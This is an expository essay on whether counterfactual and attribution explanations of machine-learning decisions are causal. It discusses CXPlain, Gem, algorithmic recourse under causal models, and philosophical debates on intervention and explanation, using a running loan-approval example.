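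Preparing the scores takes N(p + 1) runs of the original model for N past cases with p inputs. For 10,000 loans and 20 inputs, that is 210,000 runs, far fewer than an exhaustive search for causes would need. Afterwards, the explainer produces scores for a new case without running the original model.

The explainer can be wrong, so Schwab and Karlen train several, each on a different random sample of the past cases, and treat wide disagreement among them as a warning. On images of handwritten digits, disagreement among as few as five explainers tracked the errors in their rankings significantly better than random guesses did.

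### Why the assumptions are safer for a model

Schwab and Karlen start from Granger's two assumptions when they argue that these scores are causal. They accept that nobody can generally verify either assumption from observational data. An economist who finds that one series helps to predict another can't rule out an unrecorded cause of both, and may not know which change came first.

Schwab and Karlen argue that, for a model, we know in advance that both assumptions are true. The inputs always come before the output, since the function has to receive x before it can return f(x). The list of relevant variables is also complete, because on deterministic hardware and software only the inputs influence the output. A borrower's health may affect whether they repay, but it can't affect ŷ unless it changes one of the inputs. Schwab and Karlen conclude that we can use Granger's definition to measure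 how far an input caused an improvement in the model's predictions.

Baron relies on the same feature of models to show that changing an input causes a change in ŷ. Schwab and Karlen use it to justify a score for the change in error. The error also depends on y, and critics question whether such a score measures a cause of the output.

Schwab and Karlen write that the associations CXPlain finds are causal only in the sense that the inputs improved the model's predictive performance, and that they do not "in any way" indicate a causal relationship in the real world. In the loan example, the score of 83% for savings means that the model would have predicted this borrower's repayment much less well without the savings figure, not that having savings helped the borrower to repay.

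### Tests on digits and animals

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, with 99.85% accuracy. The other distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. Masking a single pixel rarely affects such a model, so CXPlain scored 196 small square blocks per image.

The researchers compared CXPlain with several other methods on 100 test images from each collection. Besides LIME and SHAP, these included DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and two methods, Simple Gradient and Integrated Gradients, that use the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Each method ranked the pixels by importance. The researchers then masked the top 10% of pixels in the digits, or the top 30% in the photographs, and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell:

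Δlog-odds = log-odds(p before masking) − log-odds(p after masking)

where log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If masking lowers the probability of "8" from 0.99 to 0.5, the log-odds fall from about 4.6 to 0, a change of 4.6. A larger change means that the method did better at finding pixels that the classifier relied on.

| Images | Best competing method | Result for CXPlain |
|---|---|---|
| 8s and 3s | DeepSHAP | about as good |
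| gorillas and zebras | LIME | significantly better (p < 0.01) |

On the digits, an explainer built as a U-net, a type of network designed for marking regions of images, did significantly better than one built as a simpler general-purpose network (p < 0.001). The two gradient methods did relatively poorly on both collections. CXPlain was much faster than LIME and SHAP once its explainer had been trained.

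This test intervenes on the model's inputs, so it can show that the output depends on the pixels a method ranks highest, and that one method finds such pixels better than another. But it masks all the top pixels at once, so a method could do well while dividing the credit among them wrongly. It also measures the change in ŷ without using y, so it doesn't directly check whether the scores reflect the pixels' effect on the error. CXPlain also had some advantage because it learned from the effects of masking, and the test masked pixels too.

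Schwab and Karlen also compared the methods by eye. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP assigned considerable importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain assigned almost all the importance to the gorilla itself. Schwab and Karlen counted this in CXPlain's favour. This comparison is weaker evidence than the masking test, because the classifier may use the wall, in which case a faithful explanation must include it.

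### Edges in molecules and payment networks

Later researchers extended the method to graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a molecule, for instance, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) presents a method called Gem that treats each edge as a possible cause of the network's prediction.

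To classify a node, a graph neural network repeatedly combines information about the node with information about its neighbours. After two rounds, the result can depend only on nodes up to two steps away. Lin and colleagues call the part of the graph that can affect a prediction its computation graph. They argue that it contains all the relevant information, which is their version of the completeness assumption. Gem deletes one edge e at a time from the computation graph G and compares the errors:

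Δₑ = L(y, f(G without e)) − L(y, f(G))

It then keeps the highest-scoring edges as the explanation. As with CXPlain, a second model learns from these results to explain new cases quickly.

Lin and colleagues warn that applying Granger's idea directly to a graph could identify false causes, because the edges depend on one another. They therefore add rules suited to the subject. When the network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, Gem requires the selected edges to be connected, since the explanation should be a functional group, a cluster of atoms that gives the molecule its chemical behaviour. The rule is unnecessary for images of cells in a tumour, where the relevant cells may be far apart.

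CXPlain's tests removed the important parts of an input, but Gem's tests kept only those parts and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. On an artificial data set in which a node's label depends on its position in a house-shaped pattern, Gem's five-edge explanations scored 93.4%, compared with 82.4% for GNNExplainer and 71.9% for PGExplainer, two earlier methods. The results were closer on Mutag, a collection of 4,337 real molecules. GNNExplainer was slightly ahead with 15 edges (67.1% to 66.3%), and Gem led with 30 (83.4% to 80.9%). On the artificial data, Gem took about half a millisecond per explanation and GNNExplainer took more than 200 milliseconds.

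Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, adapted Gem's procedure to explain why the SAGE-FIN model flags Bitcoin wallets and transactions as fraudulent. Their data set has 822,942 wallet addresses and 203,769 transactions, and edges connect wallets to the transactions they take part in. The score for an edge is again the error without it minus the error with it, and an explanation consists of the ten highest-scoring edges that form a connected network within four steps of the flagged item.

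In one case, the model gave a wallet a 0.84 probability of being fraudulent. The explanation linked the wallet to a fraudulent transaction that involved several other fraudulent wallets. When Nguyen and colleagues removed every edge within four steps except those in the explanation, the probability rose to 0.891. For a transaction that the model considered legitimate, the probability of legitimacy rose from 0.83 with the full network to 0.91 with only the explanation's ten edges. They regard these results as proof that the edges in the explanations were the main causes of the two decisions.

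They also treat causal explanations as a reason to accept a less accurate model. SAGE-FIN had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, of 0.806 for wallets and 0.807 for transactions. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.887 and 0.920. In their view, SAGE-FIN's main advantage is that it can show auditors which connections lie behind a suspected fraud.

Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious about the word "causal" than Schwab and Karlen's argument requires. They warn that Granger causality is still based on correlation and that hidden confounders could make the explanation misleading. For claims about the model alone, Schwab and Karlen answer that nothing outside the inputs can affect the output. But an auditor who wants to know what makes a wallet fraudulent is asking about the world, where hidden confounders remain possible.

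## The view that explanations need a causal model of the world

A third group of researchers thinks that counterfactual explanations mislead people by treating facts about a person as independent of one another. A tester can change the salary field in a loan application and leave the savings field alone, but people who get a raise usually save some of it. These researchers think a good explanation needs a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, and that access to the lender's software is not enough.

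Yu-Liang Chou and colleagues made the broadest version of this complaint in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 review that Baron answers. They found that only one of the 25 algorithms they compared tries to use a causal framework like Pearl's. They concluded that the major algorithms provide "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships", and that their explanations can be wrong or biased.

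The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a method can find a cause even if its designers never used a formal theory of causation. Chou and colleagues also object that many explanation methods only approximate the model they explain. This objection applies to LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one case, but not to the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which runs the lender's own model.

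Baron replies that how income and postcode affect each other in society is separate from what made the model return a refusal. But Baron also accepts that people who want a better result need to know what they can change, as well as what caused the output. This leaves room for a narrower complaint, that a counterfactual explanation can correctly name a cause of the output and still be bad advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes the question of which factors led to an applicant's refusal from the question of how the applicant can improve the chances of approval in future. The case for a causal model of the world is strongest for the second question.

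### A raise that also increases savings

The loan rule from earlier approves a score of salary + 5 × savings of at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000, and changing the salary input alone produces an approval only at $100,000. Karimi and colleagues add an equation for how salary affects savings:

savings := 0.3 × salary + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects this person's savings, such as an inheritance or an expensive hobby. Working out the effect of a $10,000 raise takes the same three steps as the pressure gauge example.

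1. Infer the remainder from the applicant's actual figures: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Intervene by setting the salary to $85,000, while keeping the savings equation and the remainder as they are.
3. Recompute whatever depends on salary: savings = 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score = 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A $10,000 raise brings the applicant exactly to the threshold. Each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and 1.5 points through savings, so the raise closes the 25,000-point gap.

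The statement "if your salary had been $100,000, you would have got the loan" is still true of the model with savings held at $25,000. But it is a peculiar plan, because the applicant would have to earn another $25,000 a year and get rid of the extra $7,500 they would normally save. If they got the raise and saved as usual, their score would be $262,500, far more than they need.

Karimi and colleagues measure the effort of a change by dividing it by the range of values that the input takes. By that measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as the $5,000 increase in savings that an ordinary search recommends. Many applicants would find the $5,000 easier. The equation also leaves out the time it takes to save the extra $3,000 after a raise. The example shows that effects on other inputs can change which advice is best, but the ranking still depends on how one measures effort.

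Here the ordinary advice requires too much. It can also fail altogether. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a team wants to move a rice paddy to increase its yield. A model might predict a better yield at a higher altitude with the temperature unchanged. But if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving the paddy uphill may not improve the prediction at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is in general guaranteed to produce the row of data it describes only if the changed inputs do not affect the others.

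The effects of a change also depend on how a person makes it. Someone who borrows money from relatives adds to their savings and can still save part of their salary. A farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse cuts the link between altitude and temperature. Karimi and colleagues represent these as different kinds of intervention, and the software can't determine which kind an applicant has in mind.

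They also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risky customer, the ordinary search recommended waiting until he was 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which also shortened the predicted repayment period from 24 months to 22. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for one type of model and 65% more for another.

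Only the size of these differences is informative, because the causal method can't do worse when judged by its own causal model. It picks the least demanding action that works, and its options include every workable action from the ordinary search. Karimi and colleagues estimated that model by drawing the causal arrows themselves and fitting linear regressions, and no one tested the advice by following it and reapplying.

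### Changing the decision without improving the target

The savings equation does not include repayment, so an applicant could follow causally correct advice, get the loan and be no more likely to repay it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

Sander Beckers describes a similar case in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, where bank customers with more than $1,000,000 in savings rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a predictive model may learn to predict approval for anyone who has one. But the bank decides by salary and savings, so renting a box would not help a poor applicant get a loan. If the bank instead let the model decide, renting a box would get the applicant a loan but would not help them repay it, because the box is only a sign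 of creditworthiness.

König and colleagues tested how often recourse methods give such advice, using four artificial or partly artificial data sets with known causal models. In the three where people could easily alter an effect of the target, both ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse usually got people accepted but almost never improved the target. For example, when the model predicted programming skill, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's GitHub profile. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining work experience. Its advice took more effort but reliably improved the target.

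In the fourth data set, every input was a cause of the target, so nobody could game the model. Causal recourse then improved the target for about half the people who followed it. That rate is consistent with the method, which searches for an action that raises the predicted probability to the acceptance threshold of 50%.

König and colleagues argue that applicants can't rely on being accepted if they take an easier action that doesn't improve the outcome the model predicts. A lender that promises to honour advice to take such an action commits itself to misjudging people. Without that promise, the lender may be using a different model by the time the applicant returns. In their tests, other models that were about equally accurate on the same data often rejected people who had followed the ordinary or causal advice, but seldom rejected those who had followed the improvement-focused advice.

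A high chance of improvement can also guarantee a high chance of acceptance. Suppose an action has probability γ of improving the target, and the model's average prediction after the action is also γ. If the model accepts people whose predicted probability is above t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 50%, the chance of acceptance is at least (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 90%.

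Advice can even stop working because people follow it. Once many applicants have inflated their GitHub activity, a retrained model will give it less weight. In a 2025 study, König and colleagues used data on college students to predict first-year grades, and assumed a causal graph. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but didn't fall among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made the effects of the target easier to change than its causes, so the 80% is not an estimate of what would happen in a typical admissions office.

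Avasarala and colleagues change the lender's model instead of the advice. In their setup, applicants choose the actions that raise their score most for the effort. These actions affect other inputs and the target through a causal graph, and the lender retrains on the results. If applicants can raise an input without becoming better borrowers, weighting that input heavily will make later predictions worse. The lender therefore looks for a stable model, one that retraining would reproduce after applicants had responded to it.

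The stable model had a lower loss than an ordinarily trained model after people responded, both on an artificial loan data set and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Its advantage grew as the responses became stronger. In one version of the test, people could not change their savings directly, but their savings still changed substantially because they changed other things that affected savings.

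On the artificial data, full retraining did not reach a stable model when responses were strong, though a method that updated the model gradually made steady progress. Avasarala and colleagues estimated the causal links by regression and generated the target scores for the Taiwanese data with another model, so the result doesn't show that any real borrower became more likely to repay.

### Explanations meant to guide action

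Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, build causal knowledge into the search for a counterfactual explanation. Their main example is advice to get a master's degree without getting older. Many people of the applicant's age may have a master's degree, so the suggested row of data looks plausible, but the applicant can't follow the advice because studying takes time. Mahajan et al. argue that statistical checks alone can't detect this problem.

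Their method changes how the search measures distance. An ordinary search compares the new savings figure with the old one. Mahajan and colleagues compare it with the figure that the causal model predicts from the new salary:

distance for savings = |new savings − predicted savings given the new salary|

If the average remainder is zero, the prediction for a salary of $85,000 is $25,500, so the search favours savings that are typical for that salary. The three-step calculation gives $28,000 because it keeps this applicant's remainder of $2,500. Mahajan's method can therefore rule out absurd combinations of salary and savings, but it predicts less exactly what would happen to a particular person.

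Beckers claims more generally that explanations meant to guide action are causal explanations and so require a causal model of the real system. Such an explanation should also specify what the person must not change. In one of Beckers's examples, savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. A bank tells an applicant that an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 are enough for a loan. They result in $40,000 in savings and a score of $250,000, which is enough as long as the applicant doesn't spend the savings. But the applicant decides that such high savings are unnecessary and spends $20,000. The score falls to $150,000, and the bank refuses the loan. Telling the applicant not to spend the savings would have prevented this.

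Beckers holds that explanations need a causal model of the world only when they are meant to guide action. For understanding or auditing the software itself, Beckers considers measures of association appropriate. Baron would describe some of that information as causal, but both agree that auditing the software doesn't require a theory of how people save money.

König and colleagues make a similar distinction between recourse and contesting a decision. If a model denies someone entry to an event because it associates their country of origin with high Covid risk, advice to get vaccinated may help them get in, but it hides their grounds for complaint, as the advice about savings did for Alex.

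### Karimi's theorems

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, extends the argument to explainable AI as a whole and divides the field's work into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors produced them), two are about how the model and its internal mechanisms work, and two are about why the model made a particular decision and when it would have made a different one. Karimi argues that the correct answers are whatever the true structural causal model of the system implies, although researchers often complain that they have no correct answers to test explanations against.

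The formal argument has four parts:

- **Definition:** an answer to one of the six questions is accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model, M, predicts.
- **Sufficiency theorem:** under standard assumptions, such as no unmeasured common causes, anyone with full access to M can answer all six questions accurately and completely.
- **Assumption:** for any two different causal models under consideration, at least one of the six questions has a different answer in each.
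- **Necessity theorem:** a model that differs from M in an equation, or in the distribution of its background factors, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

The theorems add very little to the definition and the assumption. A correct answer is defined as what M predicts, so having M is enough to give one. The necessity theorem follows almost as quickly, because a different model is assumed to disagree with M about something, and any answer that disagrees with M is wrong by definition.

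Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares M to the Bayes optimal classifier, the predictor with the lowest possible error rate. Engineers rarely have that classifier, but it is a useful limit to work towards. One can count a classifier's errors without mentioning the Bayes optimal classifier, so it is informative to learn which classifier makes the fewest. But Karimi offers no measure of a good explanation that is independent of M. For recourse, one such measure would be how many people get a loan, or repay it, after following the advice. The experiments on recourse come closer to measuring this and are better evidence for causal models than the theorems are.

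The necessity theorem is also weaker than its name suggests, because a wrong causal model must fail on some question, but not necessarily on the one an applicant asks. A causal model could be wrong about how age affects education and still correctly predict that a raise to $85,000 would get the applicant a loan.

Different questions can require different causal models. According to Karimi, questions about the population, such as why most successful applicants are men, require a causal model of the world. For questions about a neural network's internal workings, the relevant causal model is of the network itself, with its layers and outputs as variables. Engineers can examine this model directly because they have the network. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, as an exact form of causal discovery, but with far too much detail for people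 to follow. Baron could accept all of this, since a causal model of the network is a model of the software.

Whether a question about a particular decision needs a causal model of the world depends on what the question holds fixed. If an intervention sets salary to $100,000 and savings to $25,000, the output is f(100,000, 25,000), however salary and savings are related. An equation for how savings depend on salary is needed only if the intervention sets salary and lets savings respond. The phrase "if your salary had been higher" can describe either calculation. An auditor usually wants the first, and a person planning for next year usually wants the second.

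Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. If so, how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. This claim is more modest and more plausible than what the theorems suggest.

### Advice from partial causal knowledge

In practice, people rarely know the causal model of the world, and mistakes in it can make the advice fail, even in the small loan example. Suppose the applicant saves only 20% of a raise, not 30%. Their remainder is then $10,000, because 0.2 × 75,000 + 10,000 = 25,000. If they follow the advice and get a raise to $85,000, they have savings of $27,000 and a score of $220,000, so they are refused again.

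| Share of a raise that goes into savings | Salary needed for approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 |
| 10% | about $91,700 |
| 20% | $87,500 |
| 30% | $85,000 |

The ordinary counterfactual explanation corresponds to the top row. A person who acts on it also relies on a causal assumption, that salary doesn't affect savings.

Estimating the share from bank records is difficult because of confounding. If steady people both earn more and save more, a regression will exaggerate the effect of a raise on saving. Karimi adds that the data needed to work out a causal graph can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

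More data can't remove all of the uncertainty. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when an action affects other inputs, nobody can in general guarantee its result for an individual without the true equations. Their proof uses two causal models that give the same results in every survey and randomised experiment. In both, a hidden factor U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. Under certain conditions, a variable equals U in the first model and K − U in the second, so its distribution is the same in both. But if a person's other data show that their U is 0, the first model predicts 0 for them and the second predicts K.

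Karimi and colleagues propose two methods for cases where experts can draw the causal graph, which shows what affects what, but don't know the equations. The first assumes that the remainder in each equation is added on and follows a bell curve. It averages over many possible equations to find an action whose expected prediction clears the threshold, with an optional safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect among people who resemble the applicant on the characteristics that the action doesn't affect.

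In tests on artificial and partly artificial loan data, both methods gave more reliable advice than those that relied on a single estimate of the equations. The second method worked better when the assumption about residuals was false.

Averages can still be badly wrong about the people who need advice. In an example from König and colleagues, a hidden trait called autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified for a job if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are. If everyone got a degree, 55% would be qualified, enough to pass a 50% threshold. But the firm's model rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and their autonomy is at most 0.55. If they all got degrees, only those above 0.45 would be qualified,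 or about 18% of them. Once these applicants make up 20% of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, so the advice to get one stops working even though a degree is a real cause of being qualified.

The search method of Mahajan and colleagues can include rules such as "age can only increase" or "more education goes with greater age" without an exact equation for either. When even such rules are hard to write down, people can label suggested changes as feasible or not, and the system learns from their labels. These methods produced more feasible suggestions than earlier ones, although a suggestion that breaks no known rule may still fail for some other reason.

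Sometimes knowing the direction of an effect is enough. If a raise won't reduce this applicant's savings, a salary of $100,000 will get the loan under the present rule, whether they save 30% of the raise or some other share. That salary may be up to $15,000 more than necessary. But if the better-paid job is in a city where rent reduces their savings, even $100,000 may be too little.

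## The view that dependence on an input is not a causal explanation

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 would have got the loan if the savings field had contained $30,000. Everyone in this debate accepts this counterfactual, but some philosophers would deny that it causally explains the refusal, even as a claim about the lender's software alone. They could give two separate reasons. One is that an output might depend on an input without the input causing it, as a sum depends on the numbers we add. The other is that naming a cause explains little unless we also know how the effect varies with it.

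### Dependence without causation

Besides the "a" in "party", Baron gives two examples of dependence that isn't causal. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but its hardness consists in having that structure and isn't caused by it. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself, but Baron points out that numbers aren't the kind of thing that can cause anything.

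These examples are a problem for the view that causation is simply counterfactual dependence. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this type in 1973, avoided the problem by requiring cause and effect to be distinct events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his definition for two events that actually happened: e causally depends on c if and only if c and e are distinct and e would not have occurred without c. Events are distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. Writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", so the two are not distinct. Saying "Hello" loudly implies saying "Hello", so those two are not distinct either.

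The condition also excludes Baron's other examples. A diamond's structure and its hardness are not two separate events, and the fact that 13 is prime is not an event, because it doesn't happen at any time or place.

### A function and a running program

A predictive model may seem to be a purely mathematical object, a function f. If f is the loan rule and the inputs are 75,000 and 25,000, the score has to be 200,000, just as the square of 2 has to be 4. The 2 doesn't cause the 4, since there is no process between them that could take time or be interrupted. If the model's output is only the value of a function, saying that the savings input caused it seems to be the same mistake as saying that 2 causes 4.

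Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives a related argument that some explanations of a model's output are mathematical. Engineers define learning algorithms in mathematical terms, for example as ways of minimising an error, so mathematical facts must partly explain why a model returns what it does. Kasirzadeh compares this with insurance, where the law of large numbers helps to explain why an insurer with more customers is less likely to run out of money, although the law doesn't cause the insurer to survive. But this argument shows only that a full explanation includes some mathematics, which is also true of explanations in physics, and the inputs could still be causes.

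The best reply to the objection is that the bank runs its model on a computer. When a clerk types 25,000, the computer stores the number as a physical pattern in its memory. Its circuits then carry out a series of steps, and a moment later another part of the memory holds a pattern that stands for "refuse". Baron treats the model's receiving an input and yielding an output as events, each of a type that can occur many times.

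These events satisfy Lewis's condition. They happen at different times and in different parts of the machine, so neither is part of the other. Storing the input also doesn't imply storing the output, because the power could fail in between, or a faulty chip could produce an approval. Mathematics determines what a computer will return if it works correctly, but not whether it works correctly. Similarly, pressing the keys for 2 squared on a calculator causes a 4 to appear on the screen, although the number 2 doesn't cause the number 4.

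Causation also has a direction that equations lack. The loan formula, score = salary + 5 × savings, can be rewritten as savings = (score − salary)/5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* makes the same point about the equation linking the tides to the moon's gravity, in which either quantity can be the dependent variable. But the running software does have a direction. Typing 30,000 into the savings field raises the score to 225,000, while overwriting the stored score with 225,000 leaves the savings field at 25,000.

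The direction of explanation inside software can even be the opposite of the direction in the world. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, uses the standard philosophical example of a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse. But if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow length it is given explains the height it returns.

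The objection therefore fails if the causal claim is about a particular run of the model. It is correct about the abstract function, which has no causes or effects. But the abstract function has no current input either, because it pairs every possible input with an output. "If the savings had been $30,000" makes sense only if someone entered a different figure on a particular occasion, and that occasion is a run of the software.

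Some questions about a model do have purely mathematical answers. For example, under the loan rule, anyone with $45,000 in savings gets the loan whatever their salary, because 5 × 45,000 is already 225,000. That explains why a low salary can't harm such an applicant, and the explanation doesn't mention any event.

An explanation of this kind can still show what would have happened if things had been different. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) discusses a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, and she would have succeeded with two fewer strawberries or one more. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) explores ways to weaken the requirements for causal explanation so that non-causal explanations qualify. One way is to keep the requirement that an explanation show what would have happened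 under different conditions, but no longer require that those conditions result from interventions. So even a critic who regards the model as only a function could accept that a counterfactual explanation explains the output mathematically, though not causally.

### What counts as an intervention

Baron's argument that inputs are causes relies on Woodward's interventionism, so it matters whether interventionism can distinguish causal from mathematical dependence. That depends on what counts as an intervention.

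The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two options for what counts as changing a variable. The more permissive is to set the variable in an equation to a new value and work out what follows. For example, we can change the 2 in 2² to a 3, and the result changes from 4 to 9. The stricter option requires a coherent idea of how the same thing could change from one value to the other. The encyclopedia gives the example of a variable for whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, which determines whether it is warm-blooded. We can change this variable in an equation, but we have no clear idea of what it would mean to turn a kitten into a lizard. On the stricter view, then, being a kitten doesn't cause warm-bloodedness.

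The stricter view is right about models. The number 2 can't become the number 3, but a memory cell that holds 25,000 can later hold 30,000 and still be the same cell.

Baron follows Pearl in choosing the permissive option, and changes variables directly without adding a cause that changes them. On its own, this test would count 2 as a cause of 4, so Baron's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the variables describe events in a machine. This gap in the argument is small, because a tester who edits a field carries out an intervention that also meets the stricter standard.

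But even the stricter standard may not be enough. *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation* (Emmerson, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. When Socrates died from drinking hemlock, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. If his friend Crito had knocked the cup from his hand, Socrates would have lived and she would not have become a widow then. So a physically possible intervention on his death would have changed whether she became a widow. Yet Kim denied that the death caused her widowhood, partly because she became a widow the moment he died, however far away she was. Emmerson concludes that a relation can hold under possible interventions without being causal, and notes that Woodward now accepts this example as non-causal.

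The loan decision could include a step like this if the bank's rules define a refused application as one with a score below 225,000. An application would then be refused as soon as it scored 200,000, just as Xanthippe became a widow as soon as Socrates died. The low score wouldn't cause the refusal, because being refused would simply mean having a low score. Interventionism therefore needs something like Lewis's requirement that cause and effect be distinct. Even with that requirement, the savings entry still causes the computer to store a low score and print a rejection letter, and those are the effects that matter to the applicant.

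### One changed case and a general rule

The other objection is that the savings input is a cause of the refusal, but naming it is not enough to explain the refusal. Baron acknowledges that Woodward requires an explanation to include both a cause and a generalisation connecting it to its effect.

Woodward defines an explanation of why Y has the value y as a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, together with a statement that X actually has the value x. G must be at least approximately true and must yield y when an intervention sets X to x. It must also correctly predict a different value of Y for at least one intervention that sets X to some other value.

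White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, apply this definition to AI. In their example, a bank's model rejects a loan application from Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, and the bank tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of $35,000. White and Garcez accept that this identifies some of the causes of the output, but they call it shallow because it doesn't give the relative importance of the causes, how the output changes with each of them, or whether they interact. For example, a rise in income might have had no effect until it reached exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA.

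The loan rule has the same problem. The applicant learns that $30,000 in savings would have produced an approval with the salary unchanged. At least three rules are consistent with that statement and with the original refusal:

- **Rule A**, the actual rule: salary + 5 × savings must be at least $225,000.
- **Rule B**: savings must be at least $30,000, and salary doesn't count.
- **Rule C**: salary must be at least $75,000 and savings at least $30,000.

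They give different results for other applications:

| Salary | Savings | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,000 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| $70,000 | $30,000 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| $70,000 | $31,000 | approve | approve | refuse |

An applicant who knows only the one changed case can't tell which column applies. An applicant who knows Rule A can see that the application was $25,000 short, that a dollar of savings counts as much as five dollars of salary, and that no other field matters. They can also calculate the savings they need at any salary as (225,000 − salary)/5.

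Buijsman argues for general rules with the example of a baseball breaking a window. Hearing that the window would have survived if the ball had been slower is helpful, but Buijsman thinks this is only because we infer the rule that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been heavy enough, since the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching it. This is just as true, but it baffles anyone who doesn't think of gravity.

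Buijsman cites an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The comparison shows that the shovel's colour made a difference. A rule such as "the classifier tends to label a picture a banana when it is mostly yellow" would explain the mistake better and suggest where to expect others.

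Buijsman also sets the demanding standard that a single rule must cover both the actual case and the changed one. LORE, a method that explains individual decisions, might report that the model refuses a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and separately that it would approve the application with an income above 900. Neither rule covers incomes between 800 and 900. Buijsman therefore concludes that LORE comes close to giving an explanation but doesn't succeed.

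That verdict seems too strict. As Buijsman notes, Woodward's definition lets a generalisation cover just one case with a different outcome. We could therefore write the applicant's counterfactual as a short rule: with a salary of $75,000, savings of $25,000 lead to a refusal and savings of $30,000 to an approval. This rule relates a change in savings to a change in the output and is true of both cases, so it seems to meet the minimum standard, although it is a very poor explanation by any higher one. White and Garcez's word "shallow" is more accurate than a claim that changed cases explain nothing.

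More coverage doesn't always make a rule better. A table of every possible input and its output would cover every case, but hardly anyone could learn much from it. Buijsman prefers rules that use more abstract terms, and borrows an example from Woodward about a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet object, "because the object was red" is a better explanation than "because the object was scarlet", since it also covers other shades. But "because the pigeon was presented with something stimulating" is worse, though more abstract, if "stimulating" also covers food and a tickle on the chin.

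For a complicated model, a rule short enough to be useful is usually only an approximation. White and Garcez recommend CLEAR, a method they developed that fits an equation to the model's behaviour near one case and compares the equation's predictions with the model's outputs. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the marital status to "married" raised the network's output to 0.57, whereas CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. If a decision had required a probability of 0.6, the equation would have wrongly predicted a favourable result. Running the network on the changed case gives its exact output, but this covers far fewer cases than the equation does.

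### Explanations for a particular purpose

Wachter and colleagues did not intend their explanations to describe the causal structure of the world. They start from statements of the form "If q were false, S would not believe p", where S is a person. For instance, S may trust someone because they are a Capricorn, and would not have trusted them otherwise, even if star signs have no effect on honesty. Wachter and colleagues conclude that one can make such a statement without knowing of any causal relationship between q and p.

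But Wachter and colleagues also write that changing q "would also cause S's belief to change". Believing that someone is a Capricorn can cause trust, even though star signs don't cause honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision implies that the inputs affect the output, but it doesn't need a theory of why people repay their loans. So their disclaimer about causal structure is compatible with Baron's causal claim about the model.

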